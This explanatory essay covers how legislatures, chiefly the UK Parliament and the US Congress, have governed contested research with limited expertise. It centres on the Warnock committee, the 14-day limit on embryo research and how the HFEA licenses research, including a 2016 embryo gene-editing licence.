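# How legislatures have steered fast-moving scientific research with limited expertise

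## Why research is hard for legislators to steer, and what instruments they have

Legislatures, such as the UK Parliament and the US Congress, steer scientific research mainly by making laws about what scientists may do and by voting the public money that pays for much of the work. The executive, meaning the president or ministers and the departments under them, carries out the law and employs most government scientists. Since the 1970s legislators, few of them with any scientific training, have had to consider whether scientists may grow human embryos in a dish, move genes between species or make dangerous viruses more transmissible. They have used a small set of instruments: a fixed limit in law, a licensing body, a ban on public money, a pause in research, rules that ministers can update, and an expert office of their own. Some legislatures are now applying the same instruments to frontier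 AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### The gap in knowledge

Edward Bartlett, a Democratic senator from Alaska, described the problem in a Senate speech on 13 August 1963 (Congressional Record, 1963). He said that the money Congress voted for research and development had risen from $900 million fifteen years earlier to $14.5 billion the previous year. The president had a science office and an advisory committee to help him judge what to ask for, but Congress had no such help. Bartlett complained that its committees too often took advice from the people who had designed a programme, "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized".

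Legislators' lack of expertise is only part of the problem. Committees could call competent witnesses, but they struggled to find ones with no stake in the answer, because the people who know most about a new field are usually the people working in it. Such witnesses are harder to find in newer fields.

Bartlett proposed a small science office for each chamber, with three or four professional staff, whom he described as "scientific generalists", and a register of specialists willing to advise. He based the offices on the legislative counsel, the non-partisan lawyers who serve each chamber. Committees would be free to ignore the offices. The bill went to the Senate's rules committee, and Congress did not create its own technology advice agency until 1972, when it founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

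*The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, quotes several other members making the same complaint. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, told a hearing in 1963 that members had "to take a great deal on faith" and did not want to be rubber stamps for the administration. Chuck Mosher, a Republican on the same committee, said in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Both men were at least as worried about the balance of power with the executive as about science.

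Congress's own members have not closed the gap. The 119th Congress (2025–26) had two physicists, two chemists, one geologist, ten engineers and 20 physicians among its 541 members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). Nearly a third of the House and nearly half of the Senate had practised law. Electing more scientists would probably help less than it seems, since a physicist in the House has no special knowledge of virology, and Bartlett's own staff were to be people who knew whom to ask.

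### Three questions inside one decision

Suppose a legislature has to decide whether to restrict experiments that make a flu virus spread more easily. Members need to know how likely an escape is, how many people it could harm and what the experiments might teach. They also have to judge how much danger to the public that knowledge is worth, and whether to restrict the work now or wait until they understand it better. Legislators need help with the facts and the timing, but voters chose them to judge what danger is acceptable, which gives them an authority on that question that no scientist has.

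In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, a proponent of nuclear power, gave the name "trans-scientific" to questions that sound scientific but that science cannot answer. In one of his examples, experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half of one per cent. Detecting so small a rise directly, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about eight billion mice.

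Rare disasters pose the same difficulty. Engineers put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in ten million per reactor per year. To check that figure by experience, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and could expect only about one accident in that time. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the components, but nobody can prove that the calculation includes every way a reactor can fail.

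Science cannot supply some of the facts that legislators wait for, and an expert who gives a number anyway is relying partly on judgement. Weinberg thought a scientist's most important duty in such a debate was to say where the science ends, and that scientists with a position to defend found this hard. In John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin's dispute with most nuclear scientists over low-level radiation, neither side would admit that science could not answer the question. Weinberg concluded that the public had to be let into these arguments, despite the confusion this caused. He argued that public scrutiny had probably made American reactors safer, at a time when Soviet engineers were building pressurised-water reactors without containment shells.

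The three questions overlap. Weinberg himself called it an oversimplification to suppose that scientists supply the means and politicians choose the ends, because each choice of means has its own moral consequences. The division is still useful because a legislator can ask an expert which of the questions a piece of advice answers.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government could control it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify a rule or decide what it should forbid. By the time the harms are plain, firms, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, which Collingridge called entrenchment, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge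 and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

In an early American case, legislators acted late in this sequence. In 1832, they charged a panel at the Franklin Institute with finding out why steamboat boilers exploded, according to *Science and Congress*, The New Atlantis' history of scientific advice to Congress. The panel reported in 1836, and Congress followed its advice in creating what would become the first federal regulatory agency. The experts had a question they could answer because boilers were already exploding.

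The management writer Peter Drucker did not think better forecasting could remove the early half of the dilemma. He opposed the plan for a congressional technology office because he believed the long-term effects of new technologies are fundamentally unknowable. Collingridge shared much of this pessimism about prediction, but concluded that decision-makers who cannot foresee their mistakes should prefer decisions they can cheaply undo. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if it proves mistaken, and advised choosing options with low fixed costs where the control cost is unknown. The hard-to-correct technologies he studied, including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle, shared features such as long lead times, large units and heavy capital spending.

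Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this part of the argument. They also point out that Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against stronger interests. He also did not trust experts to speak for them. He expected experts to disagree, and he saw that money and secrecy can hide the disagreement. His example was Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Bartlett's worry also applies to this case, in which the field had too few independent experts.

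Laboratory research comes early in Collingridge's sequence, so it should be easy to control and hard to judge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that tests the dilemma against some forty years of experience, supports both expectations. It covers three cases in which scientists suggested that research itself might cause a catastrophe: the first work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms; gain-of-function research on influenza, which gives a virus a new or stronger ability; and new particle colliders at Brookhaven and CERN, which a few physicists feared might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. In each case, relevant experts disagreed about whether the danger deserved serious attention.

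The means of control were nevertheless strong. Governments paid for much of the work and could attach conditions to the money, reviewers already examined proposals, and the researchers belonged to small networks whose members knew one another. In the DNA and collider cases, the work went ahead after an assessment and no disaster followed. According to the article, this record could mean either that the assessments were sound or that humanity gambled and was lucky.

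Writers on AI now routinely cite the Collingridge dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions tend to fall behind technical change, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after it was widely deployed. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable.

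### The instruments

The most direct instrument is a *statutory limit*, a fixed rule in an act of the legislature that no regulator may waive and only another act can change. The standard example is Britain's ban on keeping a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Such a limit writes the legislators' own view of what is acceptable into law.

Under *licensing*, research is illegal unless a regulator has approved the particular project. The legislature sets the limits and delegates individual cases to the regulator, which has more time and knowledge. *Secondary legislation* delegates to ministers, who make rules under a power in an act. Each chamber usually approves or rejects these rules in a single vote, without amendment. Both instruments suit a legislature that expects to learn more later, but they reduce its control over what happens then.

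A *moratorium* is a temporary stop to a kind of research. A legislature, a funder or the scientists themselves can impose one. It settles only the question of timing and leaves the other two open, so its value depends on whether anyone uses the time to find something out. A *rider* is a condition in an annual spending law that forbids the use of public money for a stated purpose. It does not restrict privately funded work, and it lapses with the spending law unless legislators renew it, which makes it easy to undo, at least in principle.

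*In-house advice* means that the legislature employs its own experts, as Bartlett wanted, to narrow the gap in knowledge before it chooses among the other instruments. The advice itself restricts nobody. The experts typically write technology assessments, which are studies of a technology's likely effects and the policy options, usually without a recommendation.

A legislature's choice of instrument depends partly on its country's constitution. In Britain, ministers sit in Parliament, and the party or coalition with a majority in the House of Commons normally forms the government, which controls most of the Commons' time and can usually pass its bills. A department can therefore draft a long technical bill that creates a new regulator and expect it to pass. The drawback is that the ministers who propose the law also direct the scientists who advise on it, while ordinary members have no such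 staff. On matters of conscience, parties sometimes allow a free vote, letting their members vote as they choose, and ministers then have to persuade them.

The US Constitution forbids anyone who holds executive office to sit in Congress. A bill needs a majority in both chambers and then the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and most bills fail. But much of the government has to close without annual spending laws, so attaching a ban to one of them as a rider is attractive to members who could never pass it as a separate law. When Congress does nothing, the executive can still set conditions on the research it funds. The separation of the two branches also gives Congress a stronger motive than Parliament has to hire its own experts, since the executive it competes with already has thousands.

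### Three tests

Three tests apply to all the cases, though the cases differ too much for a single measure of success. One is how long the decision took, from the report or public alarm that put the question before legislators to a binding rule or a settled choice to do without one. A five-year delay matters much more in a fast-moving field than in a slow one.

One question about any legal line between permitted and prohibited research is whether it is technically sound. A sound line follows what legislators cared about and lets a researcher or an inspector tell which side an experiment falls on. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research as examples of clumsily drawn lines that incremental advances easily got around. The article traces part of the trouble to names such as "synthetic biology" and "artificial intelligence", which each cover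 a wide mixture of activities. A rule that uses such a name as its boundary will catch harmless work and miss some dangerous work.

The last test is whether researchers keep to the line and later legislators either leave it alone or move it on purpose, instead of discovering that researchers have found a way around it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a line can hold for years only because nobody can reach it yet. A measure can also pass some tests and fail others. A rider that Congress adopts within days and renews for decades passes on speed and durability, but it may fail on soundness if no scientist checked its wording.

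## A limit that non-scientists could check: the Warnock committee and the 14-day rule

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, twelve years after the first baby from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in July 1978. In 1985 members of the House of Commons (MPs) voted by more than three to one for a bill to ban research on embryos. Five years later they voted by almost two to one to permit such research for the first 14 days. The committee that proposed the 14-day limit deserves some of the credit it often gets for this outcome, but it had already reported before the first vote, and the ban might well have become law if the bill's opponents had not used up the time available for it.

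### A committee with few scientists

British scientists had been fertilising human eggs in the laboratory since the late 1960s, with little official encouragement. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes government money for medical science, refused a grant to Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, whose work later led to Louise Brown's birth. After the birth, the doctors' trade union still considered embryo experiments unprofessional. Peter Braude, an obstetrician who did embryo research in the 1980s, remarked that ministers then did "what governments do when they don't know what to do" and appointed a commission. The Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* reports his recollections, which are those of a campaigner for research.

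In 1982 ministers chose Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, to lead a committee of sixteen. Warnock (2017) wrote that the committee included two obstetricians, only one of whom knew much about how embryos develop. The members relied on Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, and on Jeremy Metters, a civil servant with scientific training.

*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), by the sociologist Sarah Franklin, draws on committee files that the government released in 2016. By November 1983 the public had sent eight letters in favour of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos. Warnock had told officials privately that she saw no objection to experiments at any stage of development. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, thought Warnock nonetheless accepted that public feeling required controls, and probably a cut-off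 point. The members had agreed not to ask when life begins, which they considered a matter of belief as much as of science. They asked instead how much protection an embryo should have, a question on which people who will never agree about when life begins can sometimes compromise.

### Why 14 days

A fertilised egg divides repeatedly and within days forms a hollow ball of cells. Most of these cells make the placenta and the membranes around the fetus. The fetus grows from a small cluster of cells inside the ball, which flattens into a disc. On about the fifteenth day a line of cells called the primitive streak appears at one end of the disc, and the disc's cells start to form the layers that become the body's tissues. The disc may produce one streak, none, or occasionally two, in which case identical twins can develop. Before the streak appears, nobody can tell whether an embryo will become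 one individual, two or none.

Officials gave the committee several possible limits to consider at a day-long meeting on 9 November 1983. These included the start of implantation in the womb (five or six days), the end of implantation (11 or 12 days), and 14 days. The Home Office's chief inspector had suggested 20 days. An American government ethics board had already proposed 14 days in 1979, when that seemed more than enough for any experiment, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* The officials warned that many proposed limits reflected only how long scientists could then keep an embryo alive, so "a breakthrough in technology" could overturn them. In December the committee chose 14 days, which some members believed most scientists already considered reasonable.

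Warnock wanted a number as well as a biological event because she was thinking about prosecutions. If the law had named only a stage of development, a scientist who kept an embryo too long could have claimed it was growing unusually slowly, and experts would have had to investigate each case. "But everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records," she wrote. In a 2008 interview with Franklin and the embryologist Martin Johnson, she added that some other scientist could always come up with a developmental point that seemed more important.

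Parliament eventually used both. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that studies the ethics of medicine and biology, the Act forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears. It treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days at the latest, not counting time in storage. An inspector can therefore check the limit from the laboratory's dated records without knowing any embryology.

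The limit therefore does well on one half of the test of technical soundness, since anyone can tell whether an experiment is within it. The other half, whether the limit reflects what people care about, is harder to settle. Croft told Franklin and Johnson that "there isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special", and she called the justification for 14 days "a bit tortuous". Warnock accepted that the number could have been slightly different. Twinning is a reason to set the limit near the end of the second week, but only for people who think an embryo's claim to protection depends on it being a single individual.

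The committee reported in June 1984. It proposed a statutory 14-day limit on embryo research and a licensing body with legal powers over fertility treatment and research. Seven of the sixteen members dissented on research, and creating embryos specially for it troubled the committee most. The Royal Society and the Church of England welcomed the report, while the Catholic Church, anti-abortion groups and many MPs attacked it.

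### The case for a ban

In February 1985 Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister then representing a Northern Irish constituency, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill as a private member's bill, one proposed by an ordinary MP instead of the government. It would have banned anyone from possessing a human embryo created by IVF without a minister's authority, which the minister could give only to help a named woman bear a child. This would have made embryo research a crime. Supporters presented a petition with two million signatures, gathered in less than two months.

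Powell made little use of religion in his speech, according to Hansard (1985), the official report of Parliament's debates. He said he would make the same plea to "an assembly of atheists in an atheist country". He thought it was probably impossible to settle when a human being begins. He asked MPs to assume that the research would produce useful knowledge and to refuse it anyway, because, he argued, using up potential human lives to obtain it offended against human dignity. He also objected to licensing itself, because he thought the decision belonged to Parliament. Under the Warnock plan, he said, MPs would surrender their judgement to a body of people, "however expert or inexpert", who would decide case by case whether to allow something inherently repugnant.

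Norman St John-Stevas, a Conservative, argued that an embryo is beyond doubt human, alive and fully capable of becoming a person, so nobody should create one for experiments. He saw no logical basis for the 14-day limit and predicted "endless pressure for its relaxation". He also disputed the need for the research. Jérôme Lejeune, who discovered the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome, was among the scientists who thought doctors could relieve infertility without it. The petitioners held that a newly fertilised embryo is already an individual human being, so they considered the benefits of the research irrelevant, as they would be if the subject were a child.

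Jo Richardson, a Labour MP, replied that the bill would make infertile women wait for a minister's permission and would end work that might prevent miscarriages and congenital disease. She added that huge numbers of embryos die naturally, and that nobody proposed to protect those lost through contraceptive coils. When a minister mentioned natural losses in the 1990 debate, an MP objected that the law was concerned with people destroying embryos, not with embryos dying naturally. The objection was fair, since a high death rate does not normally justify killing. Richardson's point about the coil was stronger, because it suggested that many of the bill's supporters did not apply their own principle consistently.

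### How a bill with a majority failed

The bill passed its second reading, the vote on its general principle, by 238 to 66. St John-Stevas had warned that private members' bills usually fail later, at the report stage, when the whole House considers amendments and opponents can talk until time runs out. Ministers did not provide the extra time he asked for. According to The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985), the Leader of the House and the Chief Whip had voted for the bill, but most of the cabinet had abstained. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, pointed out in a standard letter to the public that the bill would reject the Warnock committee's plan for licensed research (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1985).

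Powell's allies then tried to find time for the bill themselves. Andrew Bowden, a Conservative who had won first place in a ballot for backbench motions, proposed that the House sit on 7 June until it finished the bill. Other business came first, including the order for a by-election in Brecon and Radnor, normally a formality. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985) records more than 25,000 words of debate and two votes on the order, after which MPs presented petitions. The sitting had begun soon after 9.30 am, but Bowden did not rise until 2.15 pm, with only minutes left (Hansard, 1985). The bill never reached a final vote.

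According to Hansard, Ken Hargreaves, who tried to bring in a similar bill in 1986, complained that Britain must be the only Western country where a minority's tactics could stop bills with huge majorities. But the tactics worked only because ministers let them, since a government with a secure majority could have given the bill another day of debate.

### What scientists did with the time

Researchers had begun to regulate themselves. In March 1985 the MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority, according to the archive catalogue AIM25. *Species Choice and Model Use* reports that applicants had to explain why they could not learn the same thing from another species, and to show that their work was relevant to a clinical problem such as infertility or genetic disease. The authority had no legal powers, but in 1990 the health minister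 Virginia Bottomley told the Commons that the government knew of no embryo research in the country without the authority's prior approval.

They also learned to lobby. The MRC was funding two embryo research programmes that Powell's bill would have outlawed, and Braude worked on one of them. He gathered scientists and clinicians who briefed MPs and stayed in the corridors of Parliament through the night to help with amendments. The group grew into Progress, a permanent campaign for embryo research.

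The campaigners' best argument came partly from Powell. He abhorred embryo research but approved of testing embryos before implantation, which would let couples who carry a genetic disease choose an unaffected one. Many of his allies opposed both. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) traces how campaigners used this split. They told MPs that testing needed research, Powell demanded evidence that such projects existed, and scientists began producing it in 1986. Researchers had sexed rabbit embryos and transferred them successfully in 1968, but hardly anyone had pursued the idea in humans, so Theodosiou and Johnson conclude that the political fight motivated the human work.

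Their timing suggests political influence, but a method for copying tiny amounts of DNA became available in the same period. At a meeting in November 1986, Edwards reportedly danced around the room when he learned that a test might need only 75 cells. Politics and the new method probably both mattered.

Ministers meanwhile asked for views on a licensing body in December 1986 and published a white paper, a statement of planned legislation, in 1987. It offered MPs a choice between strictly limited research and what amounted to a ban. Andrew Veitch called this "a neat sidestep" in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo*. Judging by earlier votes, he estimated that four in five MPs would favour the ban.

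### The free vote of April 1990

The government introduced its bill in the House of Lords with two versions of one clause, one allowing the new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license embryo research and the other forbidding it. The Lords chose the version that allowed research. To give MPs the same choice, Geoffrey Howe, the Leader of the House of Commons, put down amendments that would have restored the ban. MPs debated them on 23 April 1990 with a free vote.

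Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, set out both cases, according to Hansard (1990). He reminded MPs that no law yet covered embryo research, so a scientist could legally try to clone a person or cross a human with an animal. Either version of the clause would therefore tighten the law. He said the critical point was the embryo's status, and called his own view of it "essentially a layman's judgment". MPs rejected the ban by 364 to 193, then approved the clause by 362 to 189. Clarke, Thatcher and Howe all voted with the majority, although Howe had proposed the ban, only to give the House a choice.

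This is one of the best devices in the British record for a legislature with little expertise. Officials did the technical drafting so that either version would work, and members decided only the moral question. MPs still had to weigh disputed claims about what research would achieve, but they did not have to design a regulator on the floor of the House. Closing the debate, Bottomley quoted the Lord Chancellor, who had said that once members appreciate the facts, the matter is "entirely for moral judgment".

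### Why the ban lost

Between 1985 and 1990 the vote for a ban fell from 238 to 193, while the vote against it rose from 66 to 364. Fewer than half of the 650 MPs voted on Powell's bill in 1985, on a Friday, when many are usually away, and the 1987 general election changed some of the membership. In *Embryo research and the slippery slope*, a chapter of the main study of the debate, the sociologist Michael Mulkay (1997) finds that researchers won over many undecided politicians and a substantial number of firm opponents, and he attributes their success to a combination of many factors. The totals suggest that the undecided mattered more than the converted opponents, but they do not show how individual MPs' positions changed.

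Delay was essential to saving the research. Mulkay records in *Political parties and ministerial tactics* (1997) that opponents of research accused the government of "making consultation a substitute for action". Ministers answered that they disagreed among themselves and had to stay neutral until a consensus formed. Jon Turney, who reviewed Mulkay's book in Times Higher Education (*Fertile ground for debate*, 1997), thought the government tacitly supported the scientists and stalled until opinion shifted. Mulkay worked only from documents, so ministers' motives remain uncertain. Delay alone would not have saved the research, because its opponents started with the petition and the majority and could have used those five years too.

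The scientists used them better. They had a mostly friendly press, and they popularised the word "pre-embryo" for the first 14 days, which made the entity in the dish sound like something other than an embryo. Then, five days before the Commons vote, Robert Winston's team at the Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancy after embryo testing. Braude remembers births, but those came later. Winston thought the news had "decisively altered" parliamentary opinion, but he was not a neutral judge, and the Lords had voted for research before the announcement. Ann Winterton (1990) argued in *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill*, a motion she put down four days before the vote, that doctors could go on testing embryos under a ban because the clause on treatment allowed it. If she was right, the pregnancy showed what past research had achieved, but the ban would not have taken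 the test away from patients. Campaigners replied that the technique still needed research.

Patients' stories alone cannot explain the change, because MPs also heard them in 1985. Infertile couples spoke on the radio on the morning of Powell's debate, and one MP who argued for research had lost his son six weeks earlier. By 1990 the campaigners could connect such stories to a research result.

Warnock believed that Parliament would never have permitted IVF or stem-cell research "if ideas had come from scientists alone". But the prestige of an independent inquiry was not enough, since MPs still backed Powell's ban eight months after her committee reported. In 1985, an MP who disliked both the ban and unregulated research had nothing else to vote for. In 1990, MPs could vote instead for a regulator, criminal penalties and a line that anyone could understand. Providing this alternative may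 have been the committee's largest contribution, and it would help to explain why the vote against a ban grew so much more than the vote for one shrank.

### Whether the limit restrained anyone

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (December 2026), Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, argued that the 14-day limit had little if any effect on scientists' freedom, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than a few days when the limit was agreed. Scientists started asking for an extension when keeping embryos alive for longer began to look feasible. She suggested that the limit was perhaps only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

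She is right about the history. Warnock wrote that until 2016 nobody had kept an embryo alive beyond nine days, and that most had lasted three to five. Turney noted that in the 1980s all sides agreed nobody should go beyond 14 days, and disagreed only about what should be allowed before then. In 1990, the limit did not stop scientists from doing anything they were able to do. The rest of the Act did restrict them, because it made it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence.

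Parliament could set the limit partly because researchers had to give up little. In the terms of Collingridge's dilemma, it acted while control was still easy, since no laboratory in 1990 had invested in studying the third week of development. The other half of the dilemma, ignorance of the harms, was not an obstacle because Parliament based the limit on a view of the embryo rather than a forecast of what research would do. The limit would have been much harder to agree in 2016, when researchers had already grown embryos to day 13.

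In 2016, Warnock recounts, scientists who had kept an embryo alive for 13 days destroyed it to comply with the law. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* describes this as the first time a theoretical limit seemed to have practical consequences, and compares the rule to a speed limit, arbitrary but useful. This one case is some evidence that researchers obey the rule when it restricts their work. The thirty years of compliance before it prove very little, because the limit had seemed only theoretical.

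Smajdor's doubt about whether the limit was a moral constraint at all is harder to answer, because Warnock and Croft both described it partly as a way to reassure people. Some people do treat it as a moral limit. Blackshaw and Rodger (2021) criticise proposals to extend it, and object that one advocate of extension ignores the committee's argument that an embryo becomes a distinct individual only when the primitive streak appears. Opponents of all embryo research reject the bargain altogether. According to *Editing out the embryo*, British talk of responsible regulation protects the practice of destroying embryos and does nothing for the embryos.

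Warnock defended the limit to the end on political grounds. Objectors in 1990 had predicted that scientists would soon disregard it, and she thought only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could answer that fear. In 2017 she reluctantly advised researchers to make full use of the 14 days before asking for more. Official bodies have since recommended a limit of 28 or 30 days, the pressure St John-Stevas predicted in 1985, but Parliament has not yet changed the law.

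## Licensing case by case: how the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority decides

Enoch Powell objected in 1985 that a licensing system would hand MPs' judgement to a committee. The law Parliament passed five years later delegated part of that judgement to the HFEA. Parliament banned some activities outright and listed the purposes that can justify research on embryos, but left the HFEA to decide whether each project serves one of those purposes and whether it needs to use embryos.

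### What Parliament kept and what it delegated

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act requires a licence for all research on embryos outside the body, but the HFEA cannot license researchers to keep an embryo past the 14-day limit or put one in an animal. Nobody may place an embryo with altered DNA in a woman, except under special rules for preventing serious mitochondrial disease.

Schedule 2 to the Act sets two tests for embryo research that the Act does not prohibit. First, the HFEA must think the work "necessary or desirable" for at least one of eight purposes, which include treating serious disease, understanding miscarriage and improving contraception. One purpose is to increase knowledge about how embryos develop, which almost any competent embryo researcher could claim to be doing. The second test is stricter because the HFEA must conclude that the research cannot be done without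 embryos, so a team with a worthwhile question still has to show that it could not be answered using mice or stem cells.

The wording gives the HFEA wide discretion, because the work only has to appear necessary or desirable to the authority. Deciding what is desirable is partly a moral judgement, so Parliament delegated some ethical decisions as well as scientific ones. But it limited the reach of each decision by restricting a licence to one project under one supervisor for at most three years, after which the team must apply again.

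### Who decides

The health secretary appoints all the HFEA's members, for up to three years at a time. The chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped to fund research that uses them. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must have one of these backgrounds, which would mean four or five out of twelve.

Parliament thus dealt with Senator Bartlett's worry about advice from people with a stake in the answer. The insiders can explain the science to their colleagues but cannot outvote them at a full meeting. Under the HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), the chair can also stop a vote if insiders make up most of the quorum. A member with an interest in a licence must declare that interest, and a decision is void if the member takes part without permission.

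The HFEA is legally separate from the government, but ministers have some control over its money. It has to consult the health department and the Treasury before it sets the fees it charges the clinics and laboratories it licenses. The health secretary can add money voted by Parliament if the Treasury agrees. The HFEA may not borrow.

### From application to appeal

A researcher first seeks approval from a research ethics committee of the National Health Service. Imperial College London's *HFEA License Applications* (2024), a guide for university staff, tells researchers to obtain this approval before they apply to the HFEA. The application includes the information and consent forms that patients will see when a clinic asks them to donate embryos. The HFEA sends the proposal to outside scientists for peer review. Its inspectors visit the laboratory before every new licence and every renewal,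 according to the HFEA's *How we regulate*. The applicant can normally reply to the inspectors' findings before the decision-makers see them.

New research projects go to the Licence Committee, which has up to seven members and a quorum of three. A lawyer advises at every meeting. Members may not abstain, and a tied vote means refusal. The committee must give written reasons, including why it thinks the project needs embryos. Routine renewals go to a panel of three HFEA employees, which leaves the committee more time for difficult cases. When officials are unsure which body should take a case, they should favour the staff panel under the standing orders, so a project that has become controversial could get too little scrutiny.

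Successful applicants must follow the HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022). They may work only on the named premises under the named supervisor, must admit inspectors at any reasonable time, and have 28 days to answer a written request for information. They must also keep records in a form the HFEA specifies and report to it every year, and they may not pay for embryos without its permission.

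An HFEA committee that intends to refuse an application must first explain why. The applicant then has 28 days to ask for a hearing or reply in writing, and a different committee, normally made up of people from outside the authority, considers the response. After a refusal, the applicant can have an appeals committee decide the application afresh. The applicant can then go to the High Court, but only on a point of law, so judges can correct the HFEA's reading of the Act but not its view of the science.

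The HFEA can suspend a licence for up to three months at a time, and it can revoke one if, for example, the application contained false information. The most serious cases go to the criminal courts. Research without a licence carries up to two years in prison, and doing something no licence could allow, such as keeping an embryo beyond 14 days, carries up to ten. In England and Wales, a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the state prosecution service, so opponents of embryo research cannot take scientists to court on their own.

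### Gene editing at the Francis Crick Institute

In 2015 Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to renew a licence that would expire on 26 March 2016. Her project, which dated from 2005, investigated how some cells of the early embryo come to form the fetus while others form the placenta, and how to grow better stem cells from embryos. She now wanted to add gene editing with CRISPR-Cas9, in which a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA and the enzyme cuts it. The cell often repairs the cut badly enough to disable the gene. Her team planned to start with a gene called OCT4, which mouse embryos need in order to produce the cells that become the body. Disabling it in human embryos could show whether it does the same job in people.

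Two inspectors visited on 20 October 2015. Their report, attached to the HFEA's *Licence Committee* minutes (2016), covers small practical matters. One incubator stood in a room shared with other research groups and had no lock, so Niakan promised not to use it until it had one. Over the previous three years the team had received 736 embryos, thawed 367 of them and found 118 good enough to use.

The inspectors' only formal criticism was that the team did not yet have ethics approval for the editing. The ethics committee had told Niakan to wait until the HFEA granted a licence, but the HFEA's rules called for ethics approval in the application. After several discussions, the ethics committee agreed to consider the request, which it received on 11 December. Each body had good reasons for its rule, but the conflict between them could easily have delayed a researcher by months.

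One peer reviewer could not support the project, doubting that the team could get enough normal embryos at the single-cell stage, when editing works best. The other asked whether the experiments would use as few embryos as possible, and suggested RNA interference, which silences a gene without cutting the DNA. Niakan answered both at length. She planned to start each new step only if the previous one had worked, and estimated how many embryos each step would need.

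Four committee members, one of them a bishop, considered the application on 14 January 2016. They preferred CRISPR to RNA interference because other studies had found it efficient and precise. They accepted that the work needed human embryos, because mouse embryos at the same stage lack some of the gene products Niakan wanted to study and stem cells cannot reproduce everything an embryo does. They decided that the reviewers' doubts about the supply of embryos should not affect the licence.

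That last decision is open to question, because if the team could not get suitable embryos, it would use up unsuitable ones and learn little, which is hard to call necessary. The step-by-step plan reduced this risk by requiring the team to stop early if the first experiments failed. The first experiments worked, and in 2017 the team reported in *Nature* that human embryos without a working OCT4 gene do not develop normally.

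The committee renewed the licence for three years, on condition that no editing began until an ethics committee had approved it and the HFEA had acknowledged evidence of that approval. It also asked to see the project's annual reports and decided to handle all future applications itself, so that the staff panel could not treat them as routine. The chair signed the minutes on 28 January, and the HFEA announced the decision in early February.

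The law did not have to change before the Authority's licence committee could allow researchers to edit the genes of embryos. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 originally barred researchers from altering the genes of an embryo's cells unless ministers made regulations to allow it. In 2008 Parliament replaced the rules for research licences, and the new ones, in force from October 2009, do not contain the bar. It kept the bans on altering embryos for treatment and on placing altered embryos in a woman. Parliament had therefore separated editing embryos in the laboratory from editing them to make a baby before anyone had a practical way to do either, and the committee only had to judge one laboratory's plan.

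The HFEA decided less than three months after the inspection, which is very quick for a legal system facing a new technique. It deserves only some of the credit, because legislators had settled the hardest question years earlier.

### Why licensing suits embryo research

The HFEA has few laboratories to oversee. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) found 121 published British studies since 1990 that used donated embryos, and three that used embryos created for research. That is three or four a year, few enough for a committee to read each proposal closely and for inspectors to know the people involved.

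Embryos are also scarce, and the HFEA can trace them. Nearly all those used in research come from fertility clinics, which need their own HFEA licences, and only 12 of about 107 licensed clinics now recruit donors for research. Patients must consent to the use of their embryos in a specific, named project. Each donation therefore leaves records at both the clinic and the laboratory. Anyone working in secret would need a clinic willing to risk its licence, or another source of eggs and sperm.

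Patients donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 and 675 in 2019. One suggested reason for the fall is that researchers have turned to stem cells. The rule about named projects, which makes embryos easy to trace, may also have contributed, because patients whose clinics have no link to a laboratory have no easy way to donate.

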